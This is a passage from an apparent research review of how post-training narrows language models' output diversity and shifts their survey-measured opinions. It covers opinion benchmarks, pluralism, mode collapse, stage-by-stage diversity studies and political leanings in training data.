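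In a separate mathematics experiment, variety helped with hard problems when the model had many attempts. With 128 tries at the hardest grade-school problems, Soft Preference Learning solved 58%, DPO solved 49%, and DPO at a slightly higher temperature solved 54%. But on easy problems with a single try, DPO solved 34% and Soft Preference Learning 24%. The advantage on hard problems also became inconsistent when both methods used a sampling rule that filters out improbable tokens.

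The method performed best at settings well short of proportional representation. In one example Slocum and colleagues use to show its benefits, α is twice β, or 0.2 when β is 0.1. If the model initially favoured neither view, that setting would still turn a 55–45 vote into 73–27 and an 80–20 vote into 99.9–0.1. The method reduces the exaggeration, but large majorities still leave other views almost no share unless α is much closer to 1, where the quality of the text begins to decline.

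Xiao and colleagues ran into that problem when they fixed the weight on entropy at 1 and dropped the starting model from the objective, so that the ideal model would exactly match the reward model's preferences. In practice, this failed to produce natural text. For OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is) was about 2,340, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. The text was probably unnatural because meaningless strings vastly outnumber meaningful ones, so even a tiny probability for each adds up.

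They then applied the entropy term only to answers that had a reasonably high probability under the starting model, and kept the usual penalty for the rest. This reduced the mismatch between the language model's preferences and the reward model's by 41% for OPT-1.3B and by 29% for Llama 2 7B. But this brings the language model closer to the raters' preferences only if the reward model predicts those preferences accurately.

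GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards instead. Their method sets a threshold for a good answer, then raises the reward of every good answer that is improbable in the starting model by enough to cancel that disadvantage. In a chat experiment with a small Qwen model, this increased the average number of distinct kinds of answer from 3.96 under a standard algorithm to 4.62, and an independent reward model also scored the answers higher. On a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning, though, the method did no better than the standard algorithm, and both scored below the starting model.

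On contested questions, that method gives every view above the threshold an equal share, whether 45% of people hold it or 2%. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) proposes *stance-distribution matching*, which lets developers set the share of each view directly, but someone then has to decide what the shares should be.

### How closely real training follows the formula

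The exact solution describes a perfectly trained model, and real models fall short of it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest reward that any method could reach for a given KL divergence from the starting model. They then trained small models to summarise Reddit posts and to answer harmful prompts safely. DPO and two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, stayed well below the limit. The much simpler method of sampling many answers and keeping the one with the highest score nearly reached it, but needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt at the largest divergences.

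Real training may still lose as much variety as the formula implies, or more. A model below the limit has gained less reward than it could have for the distance it has moved, but it may have lost variety along the way. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments, a model had to write either 1 or 2 at random and got the same reward for each. In theory, training should have preserved the starting ratio between the two numbers. With ordinary training, all but one of the runs ended with the model giving a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. Unless the starting model almost never wrote 2, training narrowed the answers further than the exact solution requires.

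Researchers disagree about the reason for such losses. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) attribute them to how reinforcement learning approaches its target, favouring some high-probability regions and neglecting others. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a flexible enough model can match a target with several peaks, but that the usual target has only one. The two explanations are compatible, because a small β makes the target narrow and imperfect training can lose more variety on the way to it.

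Stopping training early partly counters the collapse toward a single view. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty opposes but does not remove. In the simplest idealized version of training without a penalty, the logarithm of the odds between two answers grows at a steady rate equal to their reward gap, so training time plays the role of 1/β. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and people prefer one by 55–45, stopping after 10 units of time produces an 88–12 split, as β = 0.1 would. Xiao and colleagues accept that early stopping reduces the bias and believe OpenAI has used it, but they object that training still moves the model toward a biased target.

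A more basic limit is that the worked example treats each answer as one view. Real models can express the same view in thousands of ways, and the probability of a view is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings. Raters score the wording along with the opinion, so a well-written case for smaller government can beat a clumsy one for bigger government. If better formatting adds 0.20 points, it cancels out a 55–45 majority. The formula is therefore better at predicting whether answers will narrow than which opinion will remain.

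A single answer can present several views. If raters give their highest scores to an answer that explains both sides, ideal training with a small β will make the model produce that answer nearly every time. The model's outputs will lose most of their diversity, but each reader will still get both arguments.

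## What do opinion surveys show about models before and after training?

Pollsters have recorded how thousands of people's answers vary on topics such as the size of government. Researchers can ask a language model the same questions to see whether its answers vary in the same way, and whether post-training changes its answers.

The prompt gives the question, labels the options A, B, C and so on, and ends with the word "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers take only the probabilities of the option letters and rescale them to add up to 100%. If the only options are A, with a probability of 30%, and B, with 10%, the model counts as choosing A 75% of the time. Base models also assign these probabilities, so researchers can compare a model before and after training, even though the base model might never answer the question if left to write freely.

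### OpinionQA and the move towards liberals

The method became standard after Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues used it to build OpinionQA in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). The dataset has 1,498 questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, along with the answers of 60 groups of Americans defined by traits such as party, income and religion. They scored a model against a group by how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale of options to match the group's. A perfect match scores 1. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always answers "a fair amount", one step away, scores 0.67, and one that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

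"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The base models' answers were closest to those of moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants or Roman Catholics. The answers of OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, were closest to those of liberals and people on high incomes. The table compares its scores with those of davinci, an OpenAI base model.

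| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (RLHF) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The RLHF model matched every group less well than the base model did. Its score fell by 0.05 for liberals and by 0.11 for the very conservative, so it was closer to liberals only in relative terms. Some models trained on human feedback did not shift this way. AI21's resembled the same groups as the base models, and text-ada-001, a small OpenAI model, was closest to conservatives.

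The spread of the answers changed more. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave a single option a probability above 99%. For example, its answers approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, which no large group of Democrats would do. Santurkar and colleagues concluded that the model had converged on the most common views of liberals and moderates, almost to the point of caricature. Putting nearly all the probability on one option lowers the score even when that option is the most popular. If a group splits 60–40, a model that splits 50–50 scores 0.9, while one that always gives the majority answer scores 0.6.

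### From American groups to countries

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, trained with RLHF and a written set of principles. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian did not bring its answers closer to those of Russians.

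This model's answers were also concentrated. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

The study is weak evidence that RLHF in particular narrows the range of opinions a model expresses, because it does not compare the model with its base version. Durmus and colleagues were also surprised to find that the amount of RLHF had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled.

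### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can represent people who disagree, one of which is to match the spread of public opinion.

They described three kinds of pluralism. **Distributional pluralism** means matching a population's spread of answers, and **steerable pluralism** means taking on a perspective on request. **Overton pluralism** means covering all the reasonable views, which a single response can do by setting out the case for each. It is named after the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.

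These aims can conflict. A model that explains both sides every time has Overton pluralism but does not reproduce a population's 60–40 split. Each aim also has drawbacks. A distributionally pluralistic model repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and someone has to choose which population it should match. Overton pluralism can make a poor view seem as well supported as a good one. Steering can produce stereotypes. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model to answer as a Russian would, it called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 74% of the time, while about 31% of actual Russians did.

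Sorensen and colleagues suspected that alignment training reduces distributional pluralism. To test this, they gave base models and their aligned versions 741 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They put worked examples in the prompt so that the base models would reply with a letter, and averaged the results over five prompts with different example answers. The table shows each model's distance from Americans' answers, where 0 is a perfect match, and the entropy (spread) of its answers. The entropy of Americans' answers was 0.99.

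| Base model → trained version | Distance before | Distance after | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Alpaca | 0.38 | 0.41 | 1.38 | 1.15 |
| LLaMA → Tülu | 0.38 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 0.67 |
| Llama 2 7B → Chat | 0.43 | 0.56 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| Llama 2 13B → Chat | 0.37 | 0.53 | 1.19 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 7B → Instruct | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| GPT-3 → GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.24 | 0.76 |

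Every trained version gave answers further from Americans' answers than its base model did, and the results for Japan and Germany showed the same pattern. Alpaca and Tülu had gone through only supervised fine-tuning, so RLHF in the strict sense cannot explain their results.

The base models do not fully mirror the public. Measured by entropy, all of them spread their answers more widely than Americans do, while every trained version except Alpaca spread its answers less widely.

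To see how much of the match came from spread alone, Sorensen and colleagues shuffled each model's probabilities among the answer options. This keeps the entropy the same but removes any link between an option's probability and its meaning. For Llama 2 13B, shuffling increased the base model's distance from Americans from 0.37 to 0.51, while the unshuffled chat version was at 0.53. In four of the six pairs, the shuffled base model was closer to Americans than the unshuffled trained model. Much of the base models' advantage therefore comes from spreading probability across the options. Shuffling also increased the chat version's distance, from 0.53 to 0.67, which suggests that its original probabilities still carried information about which answers are popular.

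### Do the letters measure opinions?

The label on an option may influence a model's survey answer more than the option's content. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. All of the models were biased towards option A. When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, the base models' answers were spread almost perfectly evenly, whatever the question. For example, the base models split about evenly both on sex and on whether the respondent had given birth in the past year. The real population also divides about equally by sex, but most people answer "no" to the question about giving birth.

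As with reward models, a language model that answers at random will seem closest to evenly split groups. On OpinionQA's scale, a model that splits 50–50 scores 0.9 against a group that splits 60–40, but only 0.6 against one that splits 90–10. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the Pew data. The base models had seemed to resemble moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people on low incomes, who gave the most even answers in their categories. The models had seemed to represent people over 65 and widowed people badly, and these groups gave the least even answers. The researchers suggest that the shift towards liberals after RLHF could be an artefact too.

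These findings are strong evidence against reading political sympathies into base models, but weaker evidence against doing so with trained models, whose answers did vary with the question. Averaging over option orders can also make a model that always confidently picks A look undecided. Santurkar and colleagues had also repeated their analysis with the options in different orders and reported that their results held. Still, even GPT-4's answers, which were the closest to the census, were nearer to the population's than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

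Some models' survey answers depend heavily on the order of the options. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), reordering the options shifted Llama 2 13B's answers about four times as much as adding typos to the question did.

Looking only at the answer letters also hides refusals. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave ten chat models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Each statement has four options, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with no neutral option. When the prompt did not insist on a choice, four of the models never chose, and a fifth chose only once. Even the most compliant model failed to choose about a quarter of the time. The researchers read 100 of the replies that made no choice. In 95 the model said it could not express an opinion,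 and in 63 it argued both sides. Most earlier studies using the quiz had forced models to choose, which prevents the kind of answer that Overton pluralism calls for.

Small changes in wording also changed the answers. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion of the statements, instead of asking how it "perceives" them, shifted its position on the compass by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Across ten such wordings, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements.

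Röttger and colleagues then asked two models to argue a position in free text, for example in a blog post. GPT-3.5 reversed its usual multiple-choice answer on 19 statements and Mistral 7B on 23. On economic statements, about two-thirds of the changes went from left to right. But every reversal went from agreeing with a statement to disagreeing with it, so a general tendency to disagree in free text may explain some of the apparent political shift.

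### Which findings hold up

The evidence that models lean in a particular direction is better than the evidence for any exact position. Both models that Röttger and colleagues tested with ten different wordings stayed in the compass's libertarian-left quarter every time. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the quiz on similar grounds, citing earlier work in which models leaned the same way across different political tests. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave the quiz to seven newer models in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of each prompt. Larger models leaned further towards the libertarian left, though not in every language. In Turkish, the smaller of two Aya models scored firmly on the authoritarian right.

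*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used role-play instead of a quiz. Eight models worked through 20 scenarios, such as a dispute over a union, and other AI models judged the values in their responses. Seven leaned left, while Grok had no statistically significant lean. On a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left), the judges gave a deliberately balanced response 15.5, so their scoring was off-centre. The seven models still leaned left after allowing for this, with averages between 25 and 39. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen scored almost the same (25.7 and 26.1), which is a reason not to assume that post-training created the lean.

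Claims that a model represents one group's opinions are much less reliable. They depend on the wording, the order of the options, how evenly the group divides and how the researchers score a match. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) still uses OpinionQA to compare post-training approaches. Its overall conclusions hold whether it scores only a model's top answer or the whole distribution of answers, but the ranking of the approaches can change. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) found that untuned models' predictions of survey results shifted substantially when the researchers reworded the prompts.

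The best-supported finding is that models concentrate their answers on one option, partly because researchers can see this without reading the probabilities assigned to each answer letter. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked a model OpinionQA questions 50 times each while it played a described person. In 57 of 100 combinations of person and question, it gave the same answer all 50 times. That result alone proves little, because one person might well hold one opinion. But when the researchers set the model a target of 70% for one answer and 30% for another, it gave the 70% answer in all 200 attempts. This shows a limit on sampling and need not mean that the model lacks information about the other views. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) instead asks post-trained models to estimate what percentage of a group would choose each option.

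Other recent work finds the same narrowing. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), three of four small instruction-tuned models gave overly concentrated answers to American and international surveys, and training on real people's answers improved the match with human responses. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that general post-training removed half the spread of survey answers while barely improving accuracy. Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic populations kept 70–87% of their spread, while Nigeria kept 11%. On one question, the aligned model predicted "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents, although Kenyans averaged 3.44 on a ten-point scale.

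Concentration can make a model's answers more or less like people's, depending on how much people disagree. *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well models simulate human responses, found that instruction tuning helped on questions where people mostly agree and hurt on questions where they are divided. The benefit disappeared at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, or roughly a 76–24 split on a question with two options. The base models' advantage on divisive questions doesn't prove that they understand the disagreement, because a model that answered at random would also beat a confident one when people split evenly.

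Free-text responses give the clearest evidence that post-training can reduce one kind of pluralism, variety across responses, while increasing another, balance within each response. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) compared Llama 2's base and chat versions on questions with conflicting answers, taking five responses per question from each model. The base model usually argued either yes or no. The chat model more often covered both sides, and its five responses were more alike. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses RLHF to train a small model specifically for this balance, so that it presents several perspectives in one response.

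## How much variety is lost, at which stage, and is it variety worth keeping?

Much of the argument about lost variety goes back to *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a blog post by the pseudonymous researcher janus. The post compares OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When janus repeatedly asked text-davinci-002 "are bugs real?", it gave almost the same reply every time, saying that the question has no one answer and individuals must decide for themselves. It often assigned a single next token a probability above 99%.

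When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. A version of the model with further training put much more probability on 97 than on any other number, though it is hard to see why a rater would have rewarded that choice. With other wordings of the prompt, the most likely number was sometimes 33 or 42, and its probability ranged from about 10% to 70%, compared with about 1% under an even spread.

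Raising the sampling temperature did not help. At 1.4 the reply about bugs hardly changed, and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent. When janus rewrote parts of the reply and let the model continue from there, it usually returned to the same closing sentence. But the collapse depended on the prompt. When janus made the request for a number look like a session in a Python interpreter, text-davinci-002's answers were spread more evenly than davinci's.

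In the post's original title, janus attributed text-davinci-002's odd behaviour to RLHF. Several sources then told janus that OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF. janus had been discussing the behaviour as "due to RLHF" with dozens of people for months, and nobody had objected. The correction doesn't change the observations, and janus adds in it that RLHF seems to cause similar collapses too. One OpenAI model, trained too hard against a reward model for summaries, wrote every summary to a single template with recurring misspellings such as "postponees".

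Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, was less worried in an online exchange with another RLHF critic. He agreed that trained models lose entropy in many domains and that raising the temperature does not restore it, but he called the loss intentional. He wrote that almost all the differences the critics were highlighting emerge from supervised fine-tuning. The critic conceded that the same worries applied to fine-tuning, but expected developers to scale up RLHF much further.

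### How to score variety

Researchers can test Christiano's answer by sampling many answers to each prompt before and after a training stage, then scoring how much they differ. A word-level score counts the distinct words and short phrases. An embedding score uses a separate model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then computes a distance from the angle between the lists. The distance is 0 if two lists point in the same direction and about 1 if the answers are unrelated. A logical score uses a classifier to predict whether sentences from one answer imply or contradict those from another. It is near 0 if the answers imply each other, near 1 if they neither imply nor contradict each other, and above 1 if they mostly conflict.

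These scores can give different results. "The government should do more" and "the government should do less" contradict each other, but an embedding model may place them close together because they share a topic and nearly all their words. Sixteen paraphrases of one opinion could score high for variety of wording but low on every other measure. The logical score is the most relevant to concerns about a model's worldview, and experiments have found the smallest changes in that score.

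### What reinforcement learning adds to imitation

Robert Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) tested RLHF in the strict sense in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts by imitating examples, then trained it further against a reward model with β = 0.05. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from the model before the reward-model training and 16 after it. (Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the PRISM project, is a different researcher.)

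The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and in embedding distance, but the models did not differ meaningfully on the logical score. GPT-4 also rated the RLHF summaries better, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which the training had not covered. In a second task, following instructions, the RLHF model's advantage held up best on multi-step instructions unlike those it had trained on. Users constantly ask for things developers did not anticipate, so better performance on unfamiliar inputs is a good practical reason to accept some loss of variety.

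The researchers also tried using the reward model without reinforcement learning, by drawing 16 summaries from the imitation-trained model and keeping the highest-scoring one. Across different posts, the summaries chosen this way were at least as varied in wording and embedding distance as the imitation-trained model's own, while the RLHF model's were slightly less varied. The loss of variety must therefore come at least partly from how RLHF optimizes for the reward model's scores.

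When Kirk and colleagues raised β, the summaries got worse and less varied. Under the theory of concentration, a larger β should instead keep the model closer to its starting point and preserve more of its variety. They do not explain the discrepancy, but developers evidently cannot count on the KL penalty to protect variety.

The experiment starts from the imitation-trained model, so it cannot show how much variety imitation had already removed. The team found a difference in diversity on summaries but no meaningful difference on instruction following. They suspect this is because their diversity scores were designed for short texts.

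Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, asked whether a model can imitate a whole population. They borrowed an experiment in which people chose the colour they most associated with words such as "chalk" and "obligation", and did so twice for each word. If one person picks grey for "obligation" both times and another picks red both times, they probably have different associations. If everyone picked at random from the same few colours, the overall spread might be just as wide, but there would be no consistent differences between individuals. The score measures the gap between the variation across people and the variation within each person's answers, and for real people it averaged 15.82.

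This is a better test than counting different answers because it doesn't count noisy replies as variety. The team simulated 150 people per model and asked them about 199 words. They tried raising the temperature, and also giving each simulated person a race, gender, hometown, age and job. A second task asked which of two animals, or which of two politicians, was more like a third. The human answers to that task suggest that people often have different concepts of the same thing, with an estimated probability of 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians.

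Murthy and colleagues found that none of the ten models was as diverse as people, and that the aligned models were generally less diverse than the models they were paired with. But only one of the five aligned models, Llama 2 Chat, had been trained with human feedback. It was paired with its base model, so that comparison includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning. The other four were trained on AI-generated preferences. In three of those four pairs, the two models also came from different developers, so preference training is unlikely to be the only difference. The study is good evidence that simulated people vary less than real ones, but weak evidence about which stage is responsible.

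### One model, stage by stage

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) could examine each stage separately because the developers of Olmo 3, an open model family, had released a copy of the model after each stage. The study compared 13 versions with 7 billion parameters, all descended from one base model, on 15 tasks ranging from arithmetic to story writing. It sampled 16 answers to each prompt.

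The versions belong to three lines. The *Think* line learned to reason at length by imitating about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The *Instruct* line, which replies without reasoning first, had the same kinds of training but imitated answers from a wider range of sources. The *RL-Zero* line applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without imitation or DPO. The table shows the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance. The PRISM rows cover prompts from the dataset of conversations about values and controversial subjects.

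| Line and tasks | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, all 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, all 15 tasks | none | none | −7 | 93% |
| Think, PRISM | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22% |
| Instruct, PRISM | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22% |
| RL-Zero, PRISM | none | none | −5 | 95% |

Christiano was right about these models, because imitation removed the most variety in both lines. On the PRISM prompts, the Think line lost 78% of its variety overall, nearly all of it during SFT. In the Instruct line, however, DPO removed a further 23%. The researchers think DPO did little in the Think line because imitating two similar teachers had already left it with little variety to lose.

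The teachers seem to matter more than imitation itself. The developers built the Instruct line's SFT model from the Think line's rather than from the base model, so it started with most of its variety already gone. Retraining on the broader examples recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety, though Karouzos and colleagues caution that some of this may come from retraining a collapsed model, not from the new examples. The gain did not last, and the two lines finished at similar levels, 38% and 34%.

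*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) found much the same order in the older OLMo 2, using a different score. It measured how hard it was for a separate language model to predict the last of ten answers to the same prompt after reading the other nine. The score gives less weight to implausible text so that gibberish does not count as variety. On a set of everyday instructions, the average score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. SFT accounts for about three-quarters of the drop and DPO for most of the rest. On prompts chosen to invite varied answers, SFT's share was a little under two-thirds.

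Neither Olmo study can settle whether RLHF itself reduces variety, because neither model was trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model of human preferences. The 93% that RL-Zero kept is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, since a program that checks sums does not reward changes in how a model talks about abortion or taxes. RL-Zero also stayed close to the base model in quality. An AI judge comparing answers to the PRISM prompts preferred the RL-Zero models to the base model only 52–63% of the time, against 91% for Instruct and 94% for Think. Reinforcement learning could narrow the answers a lot when the reward did bear on the task. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, that stage removed 37% of the base model's variety in the Instruct line.

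The researchers also tested whether reasoning before answering made the Think line's answers alike. They suppressed the reasoning and concluded that variety did not return, so the loss must lie in the model's weights. The PRISM results support this conclusion, with an embedding distance of 0.102 without reasoning and 0.091 with it. For summaries of Reddit posts, however, the distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323 without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.353. These summaries were also much worse, so the recovered variety may not have been worth having.

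### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers?

A base model that gets a sum wrong in five different ways has more variety than an assistant that always gets it right. To find out how much of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, Karouzos and colleagues took six tasks with checkable answers and measured variety among all the answers and among only the correct ones. If post-training only removes errors, variety among the correct answers should hardly change.

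The result depended heavily on the task. When only correct answers were counted, less than 10% of the drop in variety remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, so nearly all the variety lost there consisted of mistakes. The figure was 38% on MBPP, another set of programming problems, and 57–64% on mathematics. It was 83% on instructions with checkable requirements, such as a rule about formatting, so post-training there mostly removed acceptable ways of doing what the user had asked.

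Losing correct alternatives makes it less useful to sample a model repeatedly. On GSM8K, the base model got 56% of problems right with one answer, but 80% when the researchers took the most common of its 16 answers. Think only went from 93% to 93.4%, because its answers after the first added almost nothing new. Most users would still prefer Think, since it is right 93% of the time on the first try.

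Losing variety does more harm if the one remaining answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a quiz built around popular misconceptions, every model was less accurate when scored on its most common answer than on a single sampled answer. The base model gave the correct answer at least once in 16 tries on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 19.3% for Think.

We can't tell from these results how much of the variety lost on PRISM was worth keeping, because questions about values have no answer key. Between the base model and the finished Think model, embedding distance on PRISM fell 78%, from 0.41 to 0.09, and the effective number of different answers among the 16 fell from 4.6 to 1.6. But two other scores suggest that the 78% figure overstates the loss of opinions. The word-level score tripled, from 0.24 to 0.74, so Think's answers used more varied words. The logical score fell only from 1.09 to 1.04,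 so Think's answers still contradicted each other almost as much as the base model's did. The Instruct line's logical score fell further, to 0.95.

Karouzos and colleagues cannot tell whether Think's contradictions are real differences of opinion or plain inconsistency. The classifier matches sentences by where they appear in each answer, which is a crude way to compare essays. To settle this, someone would have to read the answers and record which view each one takes. The 78% figure shows that the answers became more alike, but it doesn't show that 78% of the viewpoints were lost.

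### Many short answers in one long one

Lake, Choi and Durrett offer a less worrying explanation in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They argue that an aligned model combines in one long answer what a base model spreads over several short ones, and leaves out low-quality content. On questions with conflicting answers, responses from Llama 2's base version averaged 37 words, and those from its chat version averaged 412. Similarity between answers to the same question, measured by the share of word stems they had in common, rose from 0.17 in the base version to 0.36 in the chat version. An answer ten times as long has room to argue each side, so five such answers will naturally repeat one another.

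As a check on what had gone missing, GPT-4 rated how fully a chat model's answer covered each of the base model's answers, and how helpful each base answer was. It usually rated base answers unhelpful when they contained something the chat answer lacked. In one example, the base model had replied to a question with a block of computer data.

The method's weak point is its judge, GPT-4, which is also a post-trained assistant and may share Llama 2 Chat's idea of what a helpful answer looks like. If post-training had removed a blunt but defensible opinion, GPT-4 might well rate that opinion unhelpful, and the method would record no loss. Lake and colleagues looked over a small sample of GPT-4's ratings and generally agreed with them, but that does not rule out bias on the few answers that matter most here.

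Length does not explain all of the lost variety either. On the same questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers averaged only 98 words and were even more alike than Llama 2 Chat's, at 0.45. Combining answers also cannot explain why the model picks 97 so often, because one number cannot include the others. It cannot explain the loss of variety in stories either, because each story has only one ending. In the Olmo study, both finished models lost 63% of the base model's variety on story prompts, although an AI judge preferred their stories more than 97% of the time.

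Combining answers can also go wrong when a question has only one right answer. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 gave a balanced-sounding reply instead of saying yes.

In a second experiment, the same team tried to get chat-style answers from the base model through prompting alone, by showing it examples of the chat model's answers and a summary of the answer they wanted. On open-ended questions from internet forums, the closest of five attempts resembled the chat model's answer about as much as two chat answers resemble each other (0.33 against 0.34). On the conflicting questions, it fell a little short (0.31 against 0.36). The summaries supplied much of the content, but the base model's ability to write these answers with that help still supports the view that post-training mostly selects from what a model can already do. The experiment did not test the reverse, whether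 the chat model can still produce everything the base model could.

### Different companies, similar answers

Switching between companies' assistants may not restore much variety, because different models also give similar answers to open-ended requests. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 such requests from real users. They measured similarity by comparing the answers' embeddings, with 1 meaning that two embeddings point in the same direction. Within a single model, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it averaged 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

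The best-known example in "Artificial Hivemind" is a request for a metaphor about time. The paper reports that the answers from 25 models formed two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these similarity figures lack a proper baseline. Answers to unrelated requests score about 0.11, but that is a poor comparison because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20–32% still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains unexplained. Nobody has collected human answers to the same requests, so we cannot say whether the models are more alike than people would be.

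They also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and the weaver in only 13.6%, followed by a long tail of fires, glaciers and candles. Much of the tail came from five models that offered several metaphors in one answer. Among answers that gave only one, the river's share was 85.1%. The newer models therefore showed no substantial second cluster, and on this request they were, if anything, more uniform than the original description implies. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

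Neither study compares models before and after post-training, so they can't show that RLHF caused the resemblance between different companies' models. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share sources of data, or that text written by one company's models may end up in another's training set. They did find a possible role for reward models. In their study, 25 people rated each answer, and reward models matched the human ratings less well where answers were about equally good overall but individual raters disagreed about them. Developers who train with such reward models therefore have little assurance of keeping answers that some people love and others dislike.

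The two teams also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues tried a sampling rule designed to increase variety, but 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that developers should also address the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the rule may not work, and report that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. That fits the Python trick of 2022, which got a fairly even spread of numbers from a model that otherwise kept choosing 97.

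## Do political and national leanings come from the web text or from later training?

The training stage that removes most of a model's variety is not necessarily the one that produces its leanings. An assistant that favours bigger government whenever asked could have picked that up from the web text it learned to predict, from the example answers it imitated, or from preference training. Researchers have found evidence for all three, though critics of RLHF usually blame preference training.

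### More left-leaning documents at every stage

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) looked for political leanings in the training data itself. They took between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets, leaving out code and mathematics, and used two language models to sort them into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral.

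| Dataset | Used for | Left | Right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | Olmo 3, SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO mix | Olmo 3, DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

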